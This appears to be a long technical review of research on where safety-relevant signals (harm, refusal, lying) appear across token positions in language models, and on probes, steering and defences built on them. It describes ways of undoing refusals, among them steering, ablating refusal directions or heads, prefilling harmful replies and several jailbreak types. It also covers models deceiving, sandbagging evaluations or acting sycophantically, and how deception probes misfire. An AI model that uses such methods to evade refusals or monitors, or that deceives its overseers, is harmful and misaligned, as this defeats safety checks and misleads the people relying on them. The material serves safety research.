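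$$\min_w \; f(w) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max(0,\, d_h)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were school mathematics problems and 10% were harmful. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to malicious instructions that were not in the training data.

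| Model | No defence | Best competing defence | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% |

Llama's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 68.5% with Surgery and 64.7% without a defence, so the penalty did not stop it from learning the intended task.

These results are causal evidence that the penalty reduces harmful replies. They don't establish that changes in attention to the sink cause the reduction, because training with the penalty can change any weight in the model and exposes it to additional harmful answers and refusals. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the size of each head's activations, without reference to sinks. At its best setting, this penalty reduced unsafe replies to 9.4% in Llama and 11.6% in Gemma. Most of the benefit in Llama therefore doesn't depend on measuring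 attention to the sink.

Disabling individual heads would be a more direct test. Liu and colleagues conclude that disabling heads with positive divergence reduces harmful replies, but one sentence in their description of the experiment gives the opposite result. The test adds little support until they resolve this contradiction.

### Personas and emotions at the turn boundary

The template tokens between the user's message and the reply also contain information about how the model will speak. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compares three settings in Gemma 3 4B: the default Assistant, four role-play personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and requests for stories. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features at the five tokens between turns (an end-of-turn marker, a line break, a start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and another line break), as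 well as at the words "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply.

The analysis kept features that were often active, differed between settings and, at the template tokens, remained when the prompt was reworded. The number of these features at the final line break, where the model predicts its first word, rose from 18 at layer 9 to 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. Features for tone and subject matter accounted for much of the increase.

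The personas kept many of the Assistant's features. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each persona. Apart from one early feature, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent when the model wrote stories. Another feature, found mainly at the final line break, was active in 7.7% of Assistant samples, in 91% to 100% of samples for each persona, and in every sample that requested a story. Danilov and colleagues associate it with a state in which the model speaks as a character instead of describing one.

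These activation rates are correlations, and the prompt names the persona, so some features may reflect the prompt's meaning. The steering results are causal. Suppressing the character-related feature together with a similar one made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a role. None of 50 random directions per layer brought out the Assistant's traits or identity in this way. However, Danilov and colleagues steered at every token position, so although the experiment shows that the features affect speech, it doesn't isolate the effect of the states between turns.

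The main patterns also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where a feature at the turn boundary was inactive for the Assistant and active in nearly all role-play samples. In longer emotional conversations, its activation started at zero and reached the typical role-play level by the fourth turn. A monitor that checked only the first turn boundary would have missed this change. In three of these conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals, so the feature alone does not determine the model's behavior.

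Danilov and colleagues chose these positions partly because Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the state just before the first generated token predicts the emotion the model expresses. This is a correlation, and some of it is expected because the model chooses the first token from that state, and the first words of a reply often convey its emotion. The user's tone may also influence both the state and the emotion in the reply. Patching that one state between otherwise identical prompts would test whether it affects the emotion in the rest of the reply.

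### Averaging over positions

Some probes average a model's states over all positions before scoring them, and a sink can dominate that average. Let $c$ be the first token's state, which is the same for every prompt. The average is then

$$\bar{x} = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=2}^{T} x_i$$

The first term contains no information about the request except its length $T$. Suppose the norm of $c$ is 1,000 times that of an ordinary state. In a 27-token prompt, the other 26 states together can turn the average at most 1.5 degrees away from $c$, so the averages for the bomb and cake requests are almost identical by cosine similarity.

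Differences in prompt length can distort a difference-in-means direction when activations are averaged over tokens. Suppose the attention sink's state has 1000 times the norm of an ordinary token's state. If every harmful prompt has 25 tokens and every harmless one has 30, the sink contributes $1000 \times (1/25 - 1/30) \approx 6.7$ ordinary norms to the difference between the groups, while all the other tokens together contribute at most two. The resulting direction would mainly measure prompt length, although a researcher might call it harmfulness. The sink's contribution cancels if the prompt lengths match, and a fitted probe can learn to give the few affected coordinates little weight.

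Sinks at delimiters cause a further problem because not every prompt contains a delimiter. If a model produces massive activations at the first full stop, as Llama 2 7B can, a probe on activations averaged across tokens may separate prompts by whether they contain a full stop. The distortion also varies by layer, since massive activations occur mostly in the middle layers.

These figures are illustrative; none of the studies above measured the effect on a safety probe. Leaving out the first token removes its contribution to the average. Rescaling every state to the same length before averaging also limits the influence of sinks whose positions the researcher doesn't know in advance.

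## Signals in the tokens the model writes: reasoning and reply

From position 28 onward in the example, the model writes the tokens itself, so a decision not yet made at position 27 could be made later. This matters most for reasoning models, because if one has settled on refusing or complying by the end of the prompt, its reasoning has little influence on the outcome. For a model that has already started a harmful reply, the question is whether its states encode the harm as it writes.

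### What the first thinking token predicts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models: Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4 Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model generated one reply to each of 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless prompts of the kind that models tend to refuse by mistake. A reply counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifier models judged it to be one.

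The researchers then trained a linear probe on the last layer's state at the first thinking token to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 across models and kinds of prompt. It was 0.90 to 0.97 when they pooled harmful and harmless prompts, where telling the two kinds apart also raises a probe's score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies, reached 88%. A control probe given only the text of the first token scored close to chance, so the information is in the state rather than the choice of word.

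These scores show that the outcome is predictable, but not that the model has already decided. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests about weapons and 10% of requests about software, and decides each case only while it reasons. With equal numbers of both, a probe that detects only the topic at position 28 would reach a balanced accuracy of 90% before the model had decided anything. With only one reply per prompt, the probe's score can't show whether it detects a decision or just something that predicts the outcome.

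To find where in the prompt the signal appears, Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 equally spaced positions from the start of the user's query to its end. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end in all four models. Some rise is inevitable, since a state in the middle of a request can't reflect the rest of it. The analysis left out the template tokens because they are the same for every input, so its last point corresponds to position 22 in the example, not position 27. The analysis therefore can't show whether the post-instruction tokens strengthen the signal.

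They also measured how far apart refusals and compliant replies are during the reasoning, with $t$ running from 0 at the first thinking token to 99 at the last:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the mean states in traces that end in refusal and in compliance, and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W$ is the total variance within the two groups. In every model, $J$ follows a U shape. It starts high, drops through the body of the reasoning and recovers at the end.

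The dip could come from higher variance within each group rather than from the model becoming undecided. For example, if two groups in one dimension have means 2 apart and variances of 1 each, then $J = 4/2 = 2$. If the variances rise to 4 each, $J$ falls to 0.5, even though the means stay the same. Reasoning traces are probably most alike at their openings and endings. In the middle, the same value of $t$ can fall on any word in any argument, which raises the variance within both groups.

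### Whether the reasoning changes the outcome

Ri and colleagues next sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight final replies from every cut trace. They measured disagreement among the eight replies as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all the replies agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if each reply were a coin flip. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further with longer prefixes.

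They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning, but their measure only compares replies from the same prefix. They describe answering with no reasoning as a budget of 0%, which suggests that the model answered straight after each cut. If so, a model could refuse consistently at 20% and comply consistently at 100%, and the variance would be low at both points.

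Their other experiments partly fill this gap by comparing 32 replies per prompt with reasoning against 32 without it. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Where the outcome changed, it was no better overall. Reasoning tended to make three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and it made GPT-OSS refuse more of both.

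They also had other language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. They then generated 100 replies from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the replies, and about three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the replies already agreed. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the replies towards the new stance.

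They tested a defence that inserts a five-word reminder about safety at the start of the thinking. In Olmo 3, this cut compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reminder comes after the prompt, so it couldn't have had this effect if the outcome had been fixed by the end of the prompt. The outcome may be predictable at the first thinking token largely because the model usually begins its reasoning in a predictable way.

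Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested the influence of the reasoning more directly. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five reasoning traces and five replies from each trace, and scored every reply for compliance from 0 to 1. In all four of their models, scores varied substantially less among replies from the same trace than among all replies to the same prompt. In GPT-OSS 20B, the standard deviation within a trace was 0.003. So for some prompts, whether the model complies is not settled when the prompt ends and depends on the reasoning it then writes.

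Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point where the outcome is settled by keeping the first few sentences of a trace and letting the model rewrite the rest of the reasoning and the reply. The model continues reasoning after each cut, so this design avoids the ambiguity in the 20% result. They used 32 prompts per model, each of which had led to different outcomes in different traces.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. A Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two sentences. In GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The Llama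 model and GPT-OSS also differ in size, so the training method may not be the only cause.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, including many for which every trace leads to the same outcome, while Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts with mixed outcomes for their sentence-level test. Early commitment seems to be common in both studies, but in the distilled Llama model it often comes with the first sentence of the reasoning, after the prompt has ended, so a probe on the prompt would miss it.

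### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes models that seem to decide late whether to refuse. The researchers trained a probe to give each state a refusal score and applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking. In several reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, the score climbed to a plateau about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family, then dropped abruptly at the fixed tokens that close the thinking. This drop, called the refusal cliff, was larger in deeper layers and did not occur on harmless requests, even though the closing tokens are the same. Phi-4 and the thinking version of Qwen3, which are better aligned, showed little or no cliff.

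The researchers interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. This is uncertain because the probe was trained only on the last closing token, using examples in which harm and refusal always coincided. During the reasoning, a high score may mean only that the model represents the request as harmful. The score at the closing tokens is more likely to reflect the coming reply, because the states there resemble the probe's training data. If so, part of the cliff reflects the difference between judging a request harmful and refusing it.

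This may also explain why the results differ from those of Ri and colleagues, who trained their probes on the actual outcomes, including harmful requests that the model answered. At the same position, one probe could indicate harm and the other compliance, and both could be accurate. The results also come from mostly different model families, since Qwen3 and Phi-4 are in the early-commitment study but have little or no cliff.

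The evidence that the models can refuse these requests holds however one interprets the plateau. The researchers applied the probe separately to each attention head's output at the closing tokens and found a small set of heads that lowered the score. Zeroing the output of 3% of heads reduced the rate of harmful replies to below 10%. Their formula scales a head's output at every position, so the experiment doesn't show that the suppression happens only at the closing tokens. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the cliff and increased refusals, which suggests that the content of the reasoning contributes.

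The size of the cliff was useful for choosing training data. The researchers fine-tuned a distilled Llama model on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. This lowered the success rate of harmful JailbreakBench requests from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set. So few examples may have been enough because the model already had most of what it needed to refuse.

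### Steering with the reasoning kept, removed or rewritten

If the state at the end of the prompt determined the outcome, steering should work about equally well whatever reasoning follows. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. The study steered the model towards compliance with vectors taken from the template tokens at the end of the instruction or at the end of the thinking.

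| Reasoning in the context | Source of the steering vector | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| original | no steering | 0% |
| original | end of the instruction | 39% |
| original | end of the thinking | 43% |
| none | end of the instruction | 70% |
| rewritten under steering | end of the instruction | 94% |
| rewritten under steering, then reused | no steering | 48% |

With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points, so the source of the vector made no clear difference. Letting the model replace its original reasoning made a large difference. Steering succeeded in fewer than half the cases when the reasoning the model had written before refusing was left in place. When the model could write new reasoning under the same steering, it answered almost every request.

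The last row of the table shows the effect of the text alone. Reasoning written under steering led to compliance in 48% of cases after the researchers switched the steering off. Steering alone led to compliance in 39%, and the two effects add up to 87%, close to the 94% for the combination. The written reasoning and the steered states thus seem to contribute largely separately, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has finished deciding by the end of the prompt. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because reasoning models don't usually answer without reasoning.

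The experiment provides little evidence about which positions matter, because the researchers took the vectors from one position but added them at every position, including those in the reply. They also tested only one model, and the figures come from the layers where steering worked best.

Removing a direction gives similar results across more models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and from all the thinking tokens. Removing either kind increased compliance with harmful requests in all four reasoning models they tested. But removal worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. A single direction seems to separate refusal from other abilities less cleanly in reasoning models.

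### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) studied ordinary chat models. Its main finding, as Yamaguchi and colleagues summarise it, is that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens. A model with this pattern, which became known as shallow alignment, has learned to open with a refusal but not to stop once a harmful reply is under way.

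*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measured the weakness by supplying the beginning of a harmful reply and letting the model continue. With only 25 supplied tokens, the refusal rates of several models fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained models on harmful replies that break off into a refusal at a random point within roughly the first hundred tokens. This helps, but less so as the supplied text gets longer. After 500 supplied tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. The training is also easy to undo. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions lowered the refusal rate after 100 supplied tokens from 90% to 10%.

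Shallow alignment is a finding about behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a model that continues a harmful reply has stopped representing the harm in its internal states or still represents it there without any effect on the next word.

### Putting the assistant header back in

Zhang and colleagues found that they could often get a model to refuse in the middle of a harmful reply by inserting the assistant header again. In the Llama 3 example, this means repeating the tokens from positions 23 to 27 after, say, the hundredth token of the reply. In one version of their method, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens on a separate branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the system stops the reply; otherwise it discards the branch and continues the reply. This requires no training. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500 supplied tokens, whereas without it the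 rate fell below 25% after 100.

The second version uses a linear probe to read the state at an inserted header token. To train the probe, the researchers inserted the header after every 25 tokens of harmful and harmless replies, up to 500 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. The probes reached over 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples across all the model families tested. Probes on the last generated token, with no header inserted, did substantially worse at every layer.

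They compared several inserted tokens in Llama 3.1 8B:

| State the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|
| role word "assistant" within the full header | often the best, sometimes better than the header's last token |
| one header token inserted alone, such as the end-of-turn marker or the role word | far better than a newline |
| newline inserted alone | clearly worse than header tokens |
| last generated token, nothing inserted | much worse than header tokens |

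Part of the header's advantage may come from its uniformity. The last generated token can be any word, and the differences between words add variation unrelated to harm, whereas an inserted token is always the same. But a newline is just as uniform and does worse, so the token's role must matter too. A newline can occur anywhere in a reply, and the model carries on after it, whereas after an assistant header the model has to begin a new reply to a conversation that now contains harmful text. Safety training has taught the model to refuse at the beginning of a reply.

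Zhang and colleagues call these header tokens "safety tokens". *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on shallow alignment, uses the same term for output words such as "cannot".

The probe's near-perfect accuracy may come partly from differences in writing style rather than harm. All the harmful training replies came from a single GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, while the harmless ones came from other collections. The supplied beginnings in the main test came from the same fine-tuned model, so the refusal rates of close to 100% there have the same problem.

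The jailbreak tests are more convincing because the tested models wrote the harmful replies themselves. Checking every 25 tokens, the probe reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma 2 9B from over 50% to 2%. A probe that detected only one model's style would have missed most of these jailbreaks. The probe also wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, and it would have flagged more if it reacted only to such words.

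The signal at the header also remained after training that removed refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe still caught over 99% of harmful replies at a depth of 100 tokens after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful replies. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the inserted header produced refusals less often, but the probe still caught close to 100% of harmful replies. This fits the results on the refusal cliff, which also suggest that such models represent harm without acting on it.

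### Harm that appears only in the reply

A signal of harm in the reply might merely repeat what the model had already registered in the prompt. Chua and colleagues looked for cases where the two differ. As part of the work that led to their training method, HARC, they computed harmfulness and refusal directions for the reply as well as for the prompt. They averaged the states over the first 32 reply tokens and used three kinds of reply:

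$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

Removing the refusal direction while the model wrote produced the harmful replies. They answer the same requests as the refusing replies, so the second subtraction cancels much of the requests' content. The first subtraction does not, because the benign replies answer different requests.

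They then examined three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B: prompts that assign the model a persona, requests rewritten by another model, and requests disguised as code. The descriptions below refer to layer 27.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| persona | present | strong |
| rewritten request | suppressed | strong |
| disguised as code | about as low as for harmless prompts | weak, but above harmless replies |

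Only the rewritten requests clearly support the claim that a model can miss the harm in a prompt but detect it in its own reply. The model detected the harm in the persona prompts from the start, and it detected little harm in the code-disguised requests, either in the prompt or in its reply. The result for rewritten requests may also be specific to Llama. In Qwen2.5 7B, these requests activated both prompt directions at moderate to high levels, so the reply could add less new evidence of harm.

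Even in the clear case, the states in the reply may register harm because the reply contains new harmful text, rather than because the model changed its assessment of the request. Rewriting makes a request look less harmful, and a reply that fulfils it can be more explicit than the request. Under either explanation, the harm signal in the reply is a good reason for a monitor to read it as well as the prompt.

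The reply scores also warrant some caution, because Chua and colleagues took each one at the token where that kind of reply peaked, and peaks look stronger than averages. They used peaks because different attacks express harm at different points. The refusal scores are also puzzling, and harder to interpret than the harm scores. Successful jailbreaks scored high on the reply's refusal direction, although the second subtraction should place harmful replies at the low end of that direction.

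Chua and colleagues argue that the signal in the reply comes too late to change how the model responds. The header experiments suggest that timing is not the main obstacle, since models could still refuse after hundreds of harmful tokens when a header gave them a place to do so. In ordinary text, each word mostly continues the previous one, and the harm signal may have little influence on which word the model predicts next.

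HARC trains directions in the reply as well as the prompt, to give the model's harm signal more influence. Training only the prompt or only the reply reduced jailbreaks about as much on average as training both, but the two worked better against different attacks. Training both led to the fewest refusals of harmless requests. The method helped least against requests disguised as code, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. HARC strengthens a harm signal that already exists, and these requests produce very little signal.

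### An existing judgment or a new one

Zhang and colleagues describe the header as a key that unlocks a judgment the model has already made. The causal mask limits this claim, because the model computes the header's states only after the header is inserted. The earlier states may contain only the inputs to a judgment, such as the topic, the level of detail and the fact that the text gives instructions, and the model might first combine them at the header.

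Some results suggest that the model does make a new assessment. In one example from Gemma 2, features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text, but their activation rose sharply at the inserted header, especially at the role word and the newline after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless cases overlapped at a header placed at the start of the reply and separated further as the reply grew longer. If the model had completed its judgment while reading the request, it would not need the additional text. The header also changes the context by marking the harmful text as a finished turn and starting a new one.

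Other results show that much of the harm signal exists without any header. Chua and colleagues found the signal by averaging over ordinary reply tokens, and Leong and colleagues' template probes also worked on such tokens. The poor result for the last generated token is weaker evidence against a signal in the reply than it seems, because a single token's state is noisy and an average over many tokens might do much better.

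The most plausible account is that the reply's states already represent harm, and that the model uses this information at the header to decide whether to refuse. This would explain why the refusal features stayed inactive until the header appeared. To test this account, a researcher could remove the harmfulness direction from the reply's states only, let the header's states recompute, and run the probe on the header. If the probe's score stayed high, the model would be making a separate assessment at the header from other information in the text. If the score collapsed, the header's states would mainly be carrying over a judgment that the model had formed while writing the reply.

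## Where signals of deception and dishonesty appear

A request for bomb instructions is harmful before the model responds, but whether the model is lying depends on what it writes, what it represents as true, and often what the prompt told it to do. This information appears at different token positions, yet researchers use the term "deception probe" for classifiers that may be detecting any of it.

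### Three targets under one name

Suppose the system message in the 27-token example reads "You are a deceptive assistant" and the user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" If each word counts as one token, the prompt still has 27 positions. The model replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which puts "Sydney" at position 33.

| What a probe may detect | Where it can first appear | In the example |
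|---|---|---|
| the statement is false | the token that makes the claim false | position 33, "Sydney" |
| the prompt tells the model to deceive | the instruction to deceive | position 9, "deceptive" |
| the model is deceiving now | the reply | position 33, with a plan to lie possible from position 21 |

The statement can't be false before "Sydney" appears at position 33, since "The capital of Australia is" could still end in "Canberra". A plan to lie can form earlier, once the model has both the instruction and the name of the country, and the state at position 32 must already predict "Sydney".

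At position 33, the false statement, the instruction and the lie are all present, so a probe that works there could be detecting any of them. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where only some of them are present, such as when a model tells the truth despite an instruction to lie, makes an honest mistake, or lies without being told to.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes on "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. They chose these over deception because deception involves intent, which is hard to establish. They call a falsehood contextual if the transcript shows what the model believes, for example through an earlier tool result, and introspective if determining what it believes requires further knowledge about the model.

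Researchers label the same text differently. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) placed true and false statements after a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted the true statements as lies because they went against the user's request. The definition in *Telling FIBS* would make the false statements the positive cases.

On the relabelled data, a probe that detected only falsity would have an AUROC of 0, and one that detected only departures from the user's request would have an AUROC of 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on the relabelled data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which suggests that it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

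### Where earlier probes read

Early probes were designed to detect false statements, so they read the end of the statement. According to a comparison by Ying and colleagues, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) and Burns and colleagues (2023) both used the last token. Marks and Tegmark had a reason to read just after the final word, because the word's identity can dominate the state at the word itself. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) used the exact answer tokens, which are the words in a longer reply that give the answer.

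*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) examines activations at the token just before the answer. The researchers asked Llama 2 70B whether simple statements were true, under system prompts that told it to be honest or to lie. They also supplied the opening of the reply, such as "The statement is definitely", so the token they examined was inside the reply and the next word would be "True" or "False".

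At that position, Campbell and colleagues trained probes for the truth of the statement under one system prompt and tested them under the other. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, accuracy fell as low as 10%, which means some probes consistently gave the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result. The late probes may also have learned to detect the word the model is about to output, which changes to the opposite answer when the model lies.

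Copying attention outputs in layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. This is stronger causal evidence about layers than about positions, because the patch covered the last 25 positions together. Those positions include the supplied opening of the reply, the template tokens before it and probably the end of the user's message.

Later work probed the whole reply. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on true facts that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who build on the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that it leaves out the last five tokens of each fact. The remaining text, such as "The blue whale is the", could still be completed truthfully or falsely, so the probe has to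 learn what the instruction changed rather than whether the statement is false.

The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation, but it also sometimes flagged honest replies. A probe for the instruction to deceive can detect actual deception if following that instruction and deceiving for other reasons produce similar activations, but the training data don't guarantee this.

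### Assembling a lie before the reply

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the post-instruction tokens to prepare a lie. The prompts explicitly told the model to lie, as in "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?", and called for a one-word answer.

The first experiment used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into next-token predictions by treating it as the last layer's output. In the middle and late layers at the template tokens, the top predictions included "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The prediction switched to the next template token only at the last layer. When the model told the truth, candidate answers appeared at many positions, whereas candidate lies first appeared at the template tokens.

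The logit lens only reads states, so they also disabled parts of the model, averaging each result over 200 examples:

- Setting the MLP outputs at the template tokens to zero, five layers at a time, greatly reduced lying when the layers were among roughly the first 15.
- Blocking attention from the template tokens to the subject of the question ("Australia") disrupted the lie around layer 10.
- Blocking their attention to words such as "lie" disrupted it around layers 11 and 12.
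- Setting the attention output at the last prompt token to zero had its main effect around layer 13, where that token seems to collect the result.

The score for these results ranged from 0 for a correct answer to 9 for a convincing lie, with 3 for gibberish, so damage to the model could also lower it. The researchers report that, in a separate check, the model often did return to telling the truth. Zeroing is still a cruder test than patching.

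Huan and colleagues found no similar pattern when the model told the truth, and concluded that the model uses these tokens specifically for lying. That conclusion is too strong, since the same tokens also relayed a refusal signal in the refusal experiments. A truthful answer may need little preparation because the model can retrieve "Canberra" as soon as it reads "Australia", while a lie has to combine that fact with an instruction. Asking for the country's second-largest city would be a better control, because answering truthfully also requires more than the capital's name.

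The experiment is good evidence that the model can prepare an instructed lie before it writes anything, but it provides less evidence about lies that emerge over a long reply. Huan and colleagues measured a lying signal at each token of one such reply and found it higher than in an honest reply, especially at the tokens that made up the lie. However, the two replies contained different words, which may explain part of the difference.

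### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the choice of tokens matters when training a probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of four choices: the pair of honest and deceptive system prompts, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens. The token options were the first 5 of the reply, the first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, and the chat template's tokens alone. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in the probes' performance among the four choices, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

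| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The first row describes training data, not token positions. It means a probe trained with "Always tell the truth" and "Always tell lies" may perform very differently from one trained with a pair about exaggeration. It doesn't mean that 70.6% of the signal lies in the system prompt.

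In a balanced design, the share for tokens is

$$\eta^2_{\text{tokens}} = \frac{\text{variance of the five options' mean AUROCs}}{\text{variance of AUROC over all probes}}$$

To see how small 0.6% is, suppose the AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.10 and only the template option's average differed from the other four, by an amount $\delta$. The variance of the five means would be $0.16\,\delta^2$. For this to equal 0.6% of the total variance of 0.01, training on the template instead of the reply would have to change the average AUROC by only about 0.02. An option that helped with some prompt pairs and hurt with others could still have larger effects that cancel out in the average.

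The result makes sense because the probes' labels record which system prompt came first, and all five options read tokens that can carry that information. The three validation sets also put an instruction or an incentive to lie in the prompt, so a probe can do well without detecting anything that first arises in the reply. The small share for tokens shows that traces of an instruction are readable at many later positions, but position might matter more for a lie told without an instruction.

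The probes' failures also seem to come more from what they are built to detect than from the token position they read. On a set of lies about known facts under pressure, the standard prompt pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. A pair about giving the convenient answer instead of the accurate one raised it to 0.697. Probes trained on examples from each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the model's states contained enough information to separate the two classes. However, these probes may also exploit wording specific to one set.

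In one example, a standard deception probe appeared to detect an instruction rather than a false statement. The prompt told the model to speak for Boeing and to omit or play down damaging information if necessary. The probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. A second probe, trained with an instruction to state the opposite of the truth, classified the answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the second probe depends more on whether the statement is correct.

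### Differences within the reply

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) examines single tokens more closely, using the same kind of training data on Llama 3.1 8B. In one pair, the reply under both system prompts is "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe reads only these reply tokens, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" in the system prompt would reveal the label.

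The researchers also scored each reply token of a held-out pair separately and displayed the scores as colours over the text. The reply has the same words in both versions, so any difference in colour must come from the system prompt. The statement is unfinished and can't yet be false, so the display can show how the instruction affects each token but not where a lie begins.

The table gives AUROCs for two test sets in which the instruction and the reply no longer vary together. In AI Liar (54 examples), the honest and deceptive versions have identical replies and only the system prompt differs. The versions in Roleplaying (742 examples) share a scenario and question but have different replies.

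| Probe | Held-out training pairs | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference in means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| difference in means, average | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| logistic regression, average | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| learned weighting of tokens | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

All five probes do much better when the prompt differs than when only the reply does, as one would expect if they mainly detect the context. Probes may separate actual deception better in a larger model. Bajwa and Poesio note that the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.964 on Roleplaying in a 70B model.

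The choice of tokens matters for logistic regression but hardly at all for the difference in means on Roleplaying. Last-token regression is weak, perhaps partly because the replies in its training data stop mid-sentence. The probe is trained on the last word of a fragment but then used to score the end of a finished reply.

In Bajwa and Poesio's work on sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, the replies are short and follow a template, such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5", so the candid and sycophantic versions usually differ only in the final answer. On the arithmetic test, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.879 at the last token and 0.802 with averaging across tokens, which dilutes the answer with words that both versions share. In one example, the probe with learned weights put 0.38 of its weight on the answer token. The researchers did not check how much their probes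 rely on the reply simply repeating the user's claim.

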